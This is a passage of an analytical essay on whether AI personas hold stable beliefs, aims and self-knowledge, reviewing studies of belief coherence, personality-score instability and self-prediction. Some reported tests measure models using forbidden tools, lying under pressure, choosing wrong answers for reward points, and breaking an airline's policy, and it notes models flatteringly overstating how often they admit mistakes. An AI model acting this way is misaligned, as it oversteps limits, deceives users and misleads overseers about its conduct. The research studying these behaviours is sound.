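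Sturgeon and colleagues' measurements of what a model represents as true support part of this, because they show that something stayed steady while the model's answers changed. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, training Llama on a historical figure's answers raised the score of the figure's false beliefs by only 0.05.

But a stock of facts is what stayed steady, and this doesn't tell us what the model was aiming at, since two people can agree about every fact and want opposite things. A model can also say something other than what it represents as true without lying, just as an actor who plays Darwin and talks about the aether isn't trying to fool the audience. Smith and colleagues also found that some prompts appear to change what the model believes, and in those cases a model that contradicts what it said elsewhere may be honest both times.

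The aim has to be specific enough to help us predict behaviour. Smith and colleagues argue that reducing training loss, the measure of error that training pushes down, is too abstract to be a language model's psychological goal. They compare saying that every model wants this to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which isn't something animals think about. We can predict which way the mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go from its fear of cats. To predict this from its supposed interest in fitness, we would first have to work out what is good for mice.

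"Pleasing the user" is more specific, but it leaves open which user. The tungsten cube Claudius gave away presumably pleased the person who received it, but not the company that wanted a profit. The hypothesis that Claudius wanted to please whoever had written to it last makes definite predictions, but at least one of them is false. Claudius didn't accept the $100 offer for a six-pack of soft drinks, even though accepting would have pleased the customer and made a profit.

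### Predictions that could fail

A defender could reply that Claudius believed a friendly message would please the customer enough. But the only evidence for that belief is the failed prediction it is meant to explain. If we can choose the persona's beliefs this freely, we can make a wish to please fit almost anything it does. If it agrees with a user, we can say it thought the user wanted agreement. If it objects, we can say it thought the user would respect its candour, and if it refuses to help, that it thought the user would regret getting what they asked for.

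A fair test of the aim requires a predictor to decide what the persona believes about the user before seeing its answer, and to compare the aim with a rival explanation. Summerfield and colleagues illustrate the need for a rival explanation with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers told impressive stories, such as one about the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who was teaching a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, recorded every interaction and analysed the signs statistically. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's famous sixteen-sign sentence consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace asked whether the chimpanzees had simply learned that making lots of signs for things they wanted would bring a treat sooner.

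A model that seems to want to please people may just have a trained habit of agreeing with whatever the user has just said. The two explanations predict different behaviour when agreement would displease the user. Suppose a user mentions early in a conversation that they dismissed their last adviser for flattering them, and later shows the model a weak business plan and calls it excellent. A persona that wants to please this user should point out the weaknesses, while one with a habit of agreeing will probably call the plan excellent too. The user shouldn't directly ask for criticism, because then a persona that merely followed instructions would also pass the test.

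Another test concerns the small changes of wording that started the argument. Suppose researchers ask a model a hundred yes-or-no questions, each in a fresh thread, and then ask them again in three ways. The first set repeats the questions exactly, to measure how many answers change by chance. The second rewords them without revealing anything new about the user. The third uses the same rewording but also indicates that the user hopes to hear the opposite of the model's first answer.

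| Second version of the question | Answers that change if the model follows the user's hopes | Answers that change if wording matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 3 | 3 |
| Neutral rewording | 5 | 30 |
| Rewording that reveals the user's hopes | 40 | 40 |

These invented numbers show why the last row alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart. In the first case, revealing the user's hopes adds thirty-five changes to the five that the neutral rewording produces, so a wish to please could explain most of the instability. In the second case, it adds only ten. The other thirty or so changes are a problem for the second reply, because a persona that wants to please the user has no reason to change its answer when it has learned nothing new about what the user wants.

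Goldstein and Levinstein recommend a similar experiment with games, in which researchers would vary the prompt and see how a model's strategy changes. In the Ultimatum Game, for example, a persona that wants to win as much money as possible should make the same offer whether the researchers call the other player "Player B" or "the second player". It might reasonably offer more if they add that this player has refused every low offer so far.

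If a model passed such tests, the second reply would describe it very compactly. Suppose a 40-bit description of its aim, together with what each user had openly said, predicted 90% of the yes-or-no answers. That description would be more compact than the bit map with as few as four answers in each of the twenty threads. But if the predictor had to supply a new belief about the user for each surprising answer, those beliefs would add to the description. At 40 bits of added beliefs per thread, the description would be slightly longer than one of twenty separate agents.

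## Whether an attributed belief predicts the next answer

To predict what a persona will do, we need to know what it believes as well as what it wants, but the answers from which we infer its beliefs often conflict. Suppose a chatbot puts a patient's risk of kidney disease at 15%, but recommends against screening when a doctor asks it to screen anyone with a risk of at least 10%. The persona may have a fairly stable belief about the patient and express it inexactly, as a bathroom scale can give slightly different readings for the same person. Or it may have no such belief, and each answer may depend mainly on how the doctor put the question. We can test this by estimating the belief from some of the answers and using that estimate to predict the others. The predictions should be much more accurate if the answers scatter around a stable belief than if there is none.

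### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder ran this test in a study published in September 2026. They gave models 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the medical cases, the model read the profile of a person in a US national health survey and judged whether that person had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model read the game from an innocent player's point of view and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the social science cases, the model read a description of an experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

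For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked sixteen questions in separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from very unlikely to very likely. The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the model had to decide whether to

- screen the patient if the risk was at least 10%
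- accept a bet that won nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise
- screen the patient, given that missing a case was nine times as bad as screening a healthy person.

Anyone who wants the best result on average should say yes to all three if they put the risk above 10%, and no if they put it lower. In general, a bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1). The four sets used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and one third.

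Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model has a single degree of belief about each case, z, between 0 and 1. They related it to each yes-or-no decision by the formula

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A question with a high α tends to get a yes whatever the case, and β measures how sharply the answer depends on the belief. Smolin and Wilder required β to be positive, so a stronger belief that the patient is ill can never make the model less likely to recommend screening. The test would be worthless without some restriction of this kind, because a single number with enough decimal places can encode any sixteen answers.

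They fitted the formula to most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. In each test case, they inferred z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. Then they inferred z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability answers.

The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-5.6 Terra. The others were two larger versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions in two ways. The concordance index measures how often the predictions correctly order two cases in which the model answered the same question differently. Guessing would score 0.5, and the predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. The index measures only the order, so these scores don't mean that 80% to 95% of the predicted decisions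 were correct. The other score, R², measures how much smaller the squared error is than it would be if every prediction were the average answer to the question. For highly capable models, using the inferred belief reduced that error by 60% to 90%.

Predictions were much worse for the less capable models, and they generally improved as models scored higher on an index of general capability. Smolin and Wilder concluded that attributing beliefs to highly capable models is useful but may not have been for early ones.

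The fitted values of α and β might only record a model's habits with particular questions. To check, Smolin and Wilder fitted a version of the formula in which the model compares its belief with whatever threshold the prompt implies, then tested it on subjects and types of decision left out of the fitting. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the cases almost perfectly and had an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Habits specific to questions about kidney patients wouldn't have predicted a model's bets on werewolves. Allowing each model a second hidden number for each case didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

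Always expecting the average answer is a weak baseline, however. A doctor could probably predict many of the screening decisions from a patient's age and blood pressure, without asking the model anything, by assuming that the model will believe what the evidence supports. Dennett's predictor starts from the same assumption. A real rival to the intentional stance would be a rule such as "recommends screening whenever the profile mentions diabetes". Smolin and Wilder didn't test rules like this, which might do well on kidney disease but would be no use for Werewolf.

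We can count bits, as with Dennett's frames, to see how much inconsistency a belief of this kind can absorb. Listing thirteen yes-or-no decisions takes 13 bits. Suppose that stating the belief as one of eight levels takes 3 bits, and that predictions based on it are wrong at a rate p. The belief shortens the record if

3 + 13 × H(p) < 13

which holds until about 22% of the predictions are wrong. But if the usual answer to each question is right 80% of the time, a predictor who knows only those usual answers can already encode the decisions in 9.4 bits. The belief then has to be wrong less than about 11% of the time to be worth stating. A better baseline therefore halves the inconsistency that we can tolerate.

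### Contradictions that a predictor can foresee

Some of the contradictions that Smolin and Wilder found were systematic. Less capable models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on a stated threshold, although the two decisions were equivalent. Suppose a model puts the risk at 40%. It agrees to screen when the threshold is one third, but turns down a bet that wins two points or loses one, even though the bet would gain 0.2 points on average. If the model regularly bets only when the probability is at least 50%, its 40% belief predicts both answers. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model has a degree of belief, but doesn't hold it as a probability to which it then applies the rule in the prompt. The strongest models hardly showed this effect. For the best of them, asking once for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

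Chance also played a part. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero, the software nearly always picks the likeliest fragment of text, but Smolin and Wilder used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. To see where the variation came from, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages of reasoning about each of thirty cases per subject, without giving a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which passage the model had written.

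Much of what looks random to someone who sees only the question is predictable to someone who has read the reasoning. Evidence from the same passage generally predicted a model's answers better than evidence from a different passage, sometimes by a wide margin, but the latter usually still helped. This favours a compromise in the dispute about how many agents to count, with one shared description of a model's beliefs and a short amendment for each thread.

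The results for weaker models may be a little too favourable. Smolin and Wilder dropped cases where they couldn't read all sixteen answers automatically, which removed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases but none of GPT-5.6 Terra's. If a model tends to garble its answers when it is confused, the remaining cases make it look more coherent than it is. Every case was also a one-off judgment on a two-answer question, which is much simpler than running a shop for a month.

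### Personality scores that depend on the order of the questions

Questions about a persona's own character give a model much less evidence to reason from than a patient's profile does, and the answers seem to be less stable. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families of 2024 and 2025. The models ranged from one billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers in their weights). Each model rated how well 71 statements applied to it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers, who call their method PERSIST, collected over two million ratings by putting the statements in 250 random orders, rewording them in 100 ways, and either including or leaving out the earlier part of the questionnaire.

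Larger models were more consistent, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 points when only the order changed. Tosato and colleagues regard this as substantial instability, and think that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. For someone predicting the ratings, though, 0.3 is fairly small, since ratings spread evenly over the five options would have a standard deviation of 1.41. A model that rates a statement 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.3, and a predictor who always guesses 4 will be right nine times out of ten. A model that gives a 4 in 99% of the orders and a 1 in the rest has about the same standard deviation.

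The researchers set the temperature to zero in most of these tests, so random word choice explains little of the variation. The order of the statements caused it, but Tosato and colleagues offer no rule for which orders raise which ratings. Until there is such a rule, a predictor has to treat these changes as random.

Random changes of this size mostly leave the average predictable. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 250 ratings of one statement has a standard error of only 0.02 points. But someone who gives the questionnaire once doesn't have that average. Adding up the ratings for several statements helps only if the errors cancel out. If a particular order of statements makes a model rate itself a little more manipulative on every relevant one, its total score for manipulativeness will be too high. Tosato and colleagues found that reordering alone could shift scores for whole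 traits considerably.

Measures that might be expected to steady the answers sometimes made them vary more. Models that reasoned before answering were less consistent, apparently because they came up with a different justification each time. This comparison also included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and used a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models work badly at zero. Keeping the earlier questions in context made the four largest models in that test more consistent and the nineteen smaller ones much less so. Some statements suit a person better than a chatbot, so the researchers also wrote versions for language models, replacing "Is depressed, blue", for example, with "Focuses on negative aspects". Ratings of these versions varied about as much as ratings of the originals.

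The consistency of self-ratings also depends on the character that the prompt describes. A Buddhist monk persona rated itself more consistently than the ordinary assistant did, and a persona with schizophrenia did so less consistently. *Stable Personas* (2026) tested personas of high, moderate and low intensity and found that differences between conversations accounted for only 5.5% of the variance in their self-ratings. The instability that Tosato and colleagues measured is therefore not inevitable, though steady self-ratings may still predict a persona's behavior poorly.

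Tosato and colleagues also found that larger models rated themselves as more agreeable and conscientious, and less narcissistic, than people typically do. A generic description of AI assistants would predict many of these ratings, so an account of a particular persona's character would have to predict the ratings that the generic description gets wrong.

### A secret that changes during the game

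A persona can also give consistent answers while the choice supposedly behind them keeps changing. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; first presented at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop) had models play a version of Twenty Questions. The model had to secretly choose one item from a list of ten numbers, or of ten things such as a panda and the Eiffel Tower. A second model then tried to identify the item by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen. The original game continued without this question, so asking it couldn't affect later answers.

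The table below gives the average share of turns on which the chosen item changed and the share of games in which the model's answers visibly contradicted each other.

| Model | Numbers: turns with a change | Numbers: games with a contradiction | Things: turns with a change | Things: games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
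| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |

Almost every game included at least one change. Letting the models reason first had no consistent effect. In the number game, for example, changes became more common for DeepSeek-V3.1 (54% of turns) and less common for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (71%).

GPT-4o never contradicted itself, yet it named a new number on more than 40% of turns. This is possible because a model can switch from a polar bear to a panda if all its answers so far are true of both. Someone reading the game would think the player had picked an animal and was answering honestly about it.

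Luo and colleagues conclude that these models don't hold on to an unstated goal. Asking for the item's position in the list might prompt the model to make a new choice instead of reporting the old one, and the researchers accept that this way of asking is artificial. But if the model had kept a choice that governed its answers, we would expect it to be able to report that choice. The models also kept to their choice when the researchers put it in the text, which suggests that they otherwise failed because they had no record of it.

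How much this inconsistency matters for prediction depends on the question. If GPT-4o's chosen number has a 43% chance of changing on each turn and never changes back, it has only a 6% chance of being the same five turns later. Attributing the belief "my number is 35" to the persona is therefore almost useless for predicting which number it will reveal at the end. But if it has already said that the number is above 50, we can safely predict that it will answer "no" when asked whether the number is below 30. We can't rely on this with DeepSeek-V3.1, which contradicted itself in most of its number games.

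All the models except some reasoning versions played at temperature zero, so the changes came mostly from the growing conversation rather than from chance. An outside observer still could not have predicted them, except by ruling out items that no longer fit the answers. Luo and colleagues measured changes within games but not how often a model chose each item overall, so their results don't show whether its choices are predictable on average.

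Training can also improve hidden stability and visible consistency separately. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B on the number game with a penalty for moving away from its first choice, the share of turns on which the choice changed fell from 37% to 14%, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. When they instead trained it on the wording of its replies to the question about its choice, contradictions fell to 14% of games, while the choice still changed on 32% of turns. An outside observer would find the second version much easier to predict, although its supposed secret was less stable.

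### Favourite flowers

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, tested whether language models can answer personal questions consistently, as people usually can when asked to name their favourite flower. They took security questions of the kind that websites use to confirm a customer's identity and removed those that assume a human life, such as the name of a first girlfriend. They asked each model each of the remaining 52 questions in ten separate sessions. The eighteen models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to GPT-5 and GPT-OSS (August 2025).

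The researchers measured stability by taking the share of sessions in which each answer appeared, squaring each share, and adding the squares. A model that names vanilla as its favourite ice cream in seven of ten sessions and chocolate in the other three scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Ten identical answers score 1, and ten different ones score 0.1. A persona that always replied that it had no favourite would score 1, the same as one that always chose vanilla.

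The score also limits how well anyone can predict a single answer. The best guess is always the most common answer, and with a score of 0.58, that guess is right between 58% and about 76% of the time. The variation here is random because every session uses the same prompt (with a temperature of 0.7 for the models that don't reason first). We can still predict the overall proportions. Someone who has seen vanilla in seven sessions out of ten can reasonably expect it to be the most common answer in the next hundred as well.

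Li and colleagues found that models with higher overall benchmark scores tended to have less stable favourites, although most of the other abilities they tested improved together. This seems to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that more capable models have more coherent beliefs. The models' different ages can't fully explain the conflict, since both studies found a trend from weaker to stronger models.

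The kind of question probably matters more. A patient's profile contains evidence about kidney disease, and a capable model will weigh it much the same way each time, however the doctor phrases the question. When a persona has to choose between peonies and tulips, or pick a secret number, nothing in the prompt supports one answer over another, and a fresh thread contains no record of an earlier choice. Personality questionnaires fall in between, because training pushes a model towards agreeable answers without settling the exact rating. If this explanation is right, we should predict a persona's answers well when the prompt contains evidence for one of them, and badly when the persona has to make up a preference and stick to it.

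Researchers could test this by giving the persona a reason for its preference. If the prompt mentioned that the persona grew up beside a tulip field, its favourite flower should become much more stable across sessions, especially with capable models. As with the pirate, though, attributing a love of tulips to the persona would have to help us predict more than we could from the prompt alone, such as which picture it would choose for its office wall.

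## Whether a persona's account of itself predicts its conduct

A persona that says one thing about itself and does another can mislead people more seriously than one whose stated favourite flower keeps changing. Few users see a record of a persona's past decisions, so they learn what it values from what it says about itself and expect it to act accordingly. Seymour Cash's talk of discipline, for example, did not predict its rulings well. A persona can be mistaken about its own habits, so its self-descriptions could be poor evidence of its conduct even if the beliefs that Smolin and Wilder inferred from models' answers predict other answers well.

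### Asking models what they would do

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did in nine behavioural tests. In one test, the model answered twenty multiple-choice questions in each of many academic subjects, and after each answer the user insisted that a different option was correct. The researchers recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer, and separately asked it to predict this rate for each subject.

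Other tests measured whether models would use a forbidden tool under pressure, lie when their instructions pushed them to, or pick a wrong answer that earned more points. In another test, the model worked as an airline's customer service agent, and customers kept demanding changes that the airline's policy didn't allow. The twelve entries ranged from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and some models appeared twice, once with reasoning and once without. No model was assigned a character, so the self-descriptions came from each model's ordinary assistant persona.

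A model might predict its own behaviour correctly just because it knows how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behaviour. They also varied how much information the model had for its predictions.

| Basis of the prediction | Average score |
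|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | +0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given its own record in other situations | +0.19 |
| A different model's answer, given that same record | +0.28 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | +0.28 |
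| Average of other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | +0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

The scores are correlations. A score of +1 means that the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in line with the measured ones, and 0 means no such relation. A model that predicted the same rate for everything also scored 0. Suppose we use a model's own predictions to pick which of two subjects it gives way in more often. If the rates follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that we will pick correctly about 58% of the time. Using other models' answers about themselves would raise that to 61%, and using other models' behaviour would raise it to 68%. With a correlation of 0.04, we would do barely better than chance.

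The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is too small to show that asking about agents in general works better. But self-knowledge probably adds little, since the 95% confidence interval puts the advantage of asking about the model itself at no more than 0.03. Comparing an individual model with the +0.35 is a little unfair, because averaging many answers cancels out some of their errors. A fairer comparison tests each model's answers separately against its own behaviour, where the fit was +0.27, and against other models' behaviour, where it was +0.25.

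Larger models did no better than smaller ones at describing themselves in the four tests where Blandfort and Pawar could compare the two, although the data can't rule out a modest improvement.

### "I would not"

Correlations ignore whether predictions are too high or too low overall. A model that predicts 10%, 20% and 30% gets a perfect correlation of +1 even if the true rates are 50%, 60% and 70%. Blandfort and Pawar measured this error separately, on the six tests where a high rate means bad behaviour. When they gave models only a description, the models' predictions for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than those for AI agents in general. In the test with forbidden tools, every model denied that it would ever use one, and the denials understated the true rates by an average of 42 points.

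The wording partly explains this. "How often would you?" tends to elicit a rule, such as "I would not", while a question about typical agents elicits an estimate. In a check of the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero. This fell to 49% when only the subject of the question changed. People do something similar when they say they don't eat between meals. A user who hears "I would never lie to you" has probably learned which rule the persona endorses, but not how often it breaks that rule.

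A model's flattering prediction about itself can be more accurate than its prediction about agents in general. When models could be rewarded for wrong answers, their predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about agents in general were 31 points too high. But the predictions about themselves barely indicated which subjects would tempt the model most (+0.02, against +0.25 for the general question).

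Asking about values directly didn't help much either. Blandfort and Pawar described a conflict, for example between two things an assistant is supposed to care about, and asked the model how often it would put one before the other. The answers predicted behaviour only weakly (+0.09). Describing two situations and asking the model which one it was more likely to misbehave in worked better (+0.22), perhaps because it didn't have to admit to a particular rate.

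### Habits in everyday tasks

Users mostly want to predict more ordinary behavior. For example, when a parent asks how to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asks what device it is, while GPT gives instructions for several devices without asking. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded such habits in 18 models, each of which carried out 86 everyday tasks three times with a simulated user. A separate model classified the models' conduct on 23 points, including whether they asked questions, searched the web and admitted mistakes. The researchers then asked 14 of the models to choose from a list what they typically do on each point, repeating every question ten times with the options shuffled.

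Song and colleagues found that the behaviour a model chose most often when describing itself was also its most common observed behaviour in 50.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random choices. The self-descriptions matched other models' behaviour almost as often, in 48.7% of cases, so nearly all of the improvement over chance came from habits that the models share.

Many of the errors were flattering. When asked what they do after a user points out a problem, the models chose the answer about naming and correcting their own mistake 96% of the time, but they did this in only 23% of the relevant cases. Other errors were unflattering, as most models overstated how often they apply users' requirements inconsistently from one draft to the next. A steady hidden aim of looking good, like the aim of pleasing users considered earlier, would explain only some of these errors.

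Self-descriptions were even less useful for predicting how often a model does something. Models tended to choose the same option nearly every time they answered a question, while their conduct varied from task to task. They averaged 0.48 on a scale where 1 means that the stated and observed frequencies are identical, whereas choosing options at random would have scored 0.58. A user who takes "I ask before making assumptions" to mean "nearly always" may therefore predict the model's conduct less accurately than one who assumes every option is equally likely.

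### Questionnaires and choices

Researchers often use personality questionnaires to describe a persona's character. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers to such questionnaires with their choices in 3,200 concrete situations covering 20 traits. In one, six bags of mixed-up groceries are in a kitchen, and the model has to decide whether to sort them or leave them until it needs something. The researchers tried to make both options sensible, so that a model couldn't just pick the one that sounded better.

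A model's questionnaire score for a trait differed from the share of its choices that expressed the trait by an average of 22.7 percentage points. For a fifth of model-trait pairs, the difference was at least 40 points. It was largest for acting rashly when upset, where questionnaire scores often indicated more impulsiveness than the models' choices did.

This gap is harder to interpret than a failed prediction. Liu and colleagues scored each questionnaire by its own key and rescaled the results to compare them with the choices, but a persona that gives itself a middling rating for being organised hasn't predicted that it will sort the groceries half the time. And if a persona always rated itself 20 points too high, someone could still predict its choices well by subtracting 20. Near-zero correlations are a bigger problem for prediction because they leave no consistent error to correct. The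 study also used forced choices and open models from 2024, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current assistants doing open-ended work.

People aren't very accurate about themselves either. Liu and colleagues cite research in which self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait, such as self-control, correlated at only about 0 to 0.20. These figures measure whether people who call themselves self-controlled show more self-control than other people, while the models' figure of +0.24 measures whether a given model can tell in which situations it will behave worse. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that models know themselves better than people do.

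### Personas with assigned opinions

Those experiments mostly concern a model's ordinary assistant persona, but operators and researchers also assign models other characters. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) gave small models personas with an age, a home region, an education and sometimes an opinion to hold. They asked each persona to rate its agreement with a statement, such as "Taxes help to meet the needs of society", from 1 to 5, and asked nine more questions to measure how easily others could sway it. The researchers then paired the personas to discuss the topic, and another model rated how far each pair agreed at the end, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5.

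The personas' stated opinions predicted which pairs would agree more on average. In the main experiment, which used Qwen2.5 7B, pairs with identical opinions averaged about 4.2, and the average fell as the opinions moved apart. But pairs with completely opposed opinions still averaged between 3.5 and 3.7, and fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3, which would indicate disagreement. Someone who knew nothing about the personas could have predicted that every conversation would end without disagreement and been right more than 99% of the time.

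Mooney and colleagues estimate that opposed pairs should have averaged 1.8, assuming that opponents disagree as strongly as like-minded people agree. That assumption is doubtful, since people often look for common ground with someone they have just met, and the study had no human pairs for comparison. Another result is harder to explain by politeness. Two personas that both strongly rejected a statement agreed with each other less than two that both strongly endorsed it, and about as much as a pair whose ratings were 2 and 5. Part of this may be due to errors by the judge, a small model that may have confused agreeing with the other speaker and agreeing with the statement.

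The operator's instructions also describe a persona, and they too predict some conduct much better than other conduct. Song and colleagues told Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behaviour on each of their 23 points, one at a time. On average, the requested behaviour rose from 3.6% to 23.0% of cases. The model followed the instruction to use decorative symbols throughout in 98% of cases, but the instruction to give a source for every important claim in fewer than 7%.

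### Regular conduct and shared conduct

The personas nonetheless behaved fairly consistently. When Liu and colleagues split their situations in half and profiled each model on each half separately, the two profiles correlated at 0.93. Song and colleagues built a profile of each model from nine tasks and looked for the closest match among profiles built from the other tasks. The closest match was the same model 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% expected by chance. A persona can therefore have stable habits that an observer could learn, even if it describes them wrongly, just as a colleague who claims to be punctual may always arrive ten minutes late.

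But the predictor has to watch the right kind of work, because how a persona would handle everyday chores may reveal little about how it will carry out office tasks. In Liu and colleagues' study, a model's profile when giving everyday advice closely resembled its profile when advising on tasks (a correlation of 0.89). Its choices about what it would do itself were a weaker guide to how it carried out tasks (0.63).

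A separate question is whether the conduct is particular to the individual persona. Blandfort and Pawar best predicted a model's behaviour by averaging the behaviour of other models, without consulting the model itself. These predictions reached +0.89 for choosing wrong answers to earn points. A user who reads that a persona values honesty, and correctly predicts where it will be honest, may credit the persona's particular values, when the user would have predicted just as well from a description of AI assistants. The persona's conduct is a real pattern in such a case, but much of that pattern may be common to assistants in general.

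Some behaviours are more specific to individual models than others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in models' accuracy across subjects is specific to a model, because models largely find the same subjects hard. For breaking the airline's policy, they estimate about 97%. The average of other models' behaviour didn't help predict these violations (−0.09), so an account of the individual model had the most to add here. The models' own predictions scored only +0.11, but this was a hard test of self-knowledge because they saw only the start of a long conversation. The score also rests on only seven situations per model.

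### What an individual gain would look like

A model's self-description can correlate with its behaviour even if it contains nothing specific to that model. The invented figures below show how often one persona and other models give way to a user in four subjects.

| Subject | Other models | This persona | An informed self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Law | 40% | 20% | 25% |
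| History | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| Biology | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the persona described itself by repeating the figures for other models, its answers would still correlate with its own behaviour at 0.45, but they would fit the other models perfectly. The informed description correlates with the persona's behaviour at 0.98 and with the other models' at 0.61, because it identifies the two subjects in which this persona is unusual. If the persona's self-description contains information specific to it, that description should fit its own conduct clearly better than it fits other models' conduct, and better than the persona's account of assistants in general does. It should also improve predictions for someone who already knows how other models behave.

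There are hints that a model's self-predictions add information beyond what other models' behaviour provides. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for that behaviour, self-predictions made from the exact questions still correlated at +0.12 with the variation that remained. Most of this came from the test of giving way and a test of demographic bias. It might be self-knowledge, but a model could also predict this well by picking up details in the questions that its peers' average behaviour doesn't reflect.

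In Song and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5's self-description matched its own habits on 57% of points and other models' habits on only 32%. GPT-5.6 Terra's self-description also matched its own habits much better than the others' (70% against 52%), while Claude Haiku 4.5's matched other models' habits better than its own. Opus 5's lead is about six of the 23 points. With fourteen models in the study, one or two could come out well ahead by luck, so the result needs repeating with new questions and tasks. If it held up, a user could rely on Opus 5's self-description more than on most models', whether Opus 5 had observed its own tendencies or learned about them from text describing Claude.

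Training can apparently make a model better at predicting its next reply without making it much better at predicting how it generally behaves. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of its next reply, such as the second word, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. Its predictions of how it generally behaves hardly improved (from +0.18 to +0.19).

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a more specific test. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and measured how it changed when they edited the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 replies when two of the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to say whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved,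 even on kinds of prompt absent from their training. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the models did this by introspection, and a model could also improve by learning how such edits affect models in general. To show that it had learned something about itself in particular, a model would have to predict changes in its own behaviour better than a different model with the same training could predict them.

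## Forgetting and drift in long conversations

An accurate account of a persona's habits can go out of date during a conversation. Suppose a student asks a language model to act as a Socratic tutor, who asks questions instead of giving answers, and mentions that her exam is on 12 May. A hundred messages later, the tutor may no longer be able to recall the date. It may give an answer even though it can still repeat the rule against doing so. Or it may behave like an ordinary assistant instead of a tutor. Each of these failures affects predictions about the persona differently, although most people would call them all forgetting.

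### Losing a fact, a commitment or a character

A persona can lose a fact when a long task nearly fills the context window, because the software often replaces the older text with a summary, a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five compaction methods on long research and programming tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two other models. The summaries kept material that the agent could have reread in its files, but dropped some rules that it couldn't look up anywhere.

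If a summary leaves out the exam date, we can predict the tutor's next question about algebra as well as before. But we'll be wrong if we expect the tutor to suggest a practice exam in early May, no matter how many turns away that is. Anyone who can see the summary can check whether it includes the date.

A persona can remember a commitment and still not act on it. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something at the right moment. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can remember an intention while doing other work and act on it when the cue arrives. In *TriggerBench* (2026), GPT-4o could nearly always state a constraint from earlier in the conversation when asked, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read). But the longer the conversation, the less often it acted on the constraint when a later message called for it.

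*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) describes the same gap between remembering a commitment and keeping it, in brainstorming tasks with a fixed brief. All but one of the models could restate at least 80% of the brief after every run that put them under pressure, yet they sometimes broke it. They usually did so early in the conversation, with the first breach coming by the second turn in 72% of the runs where a model strayed and by the third in 95%.

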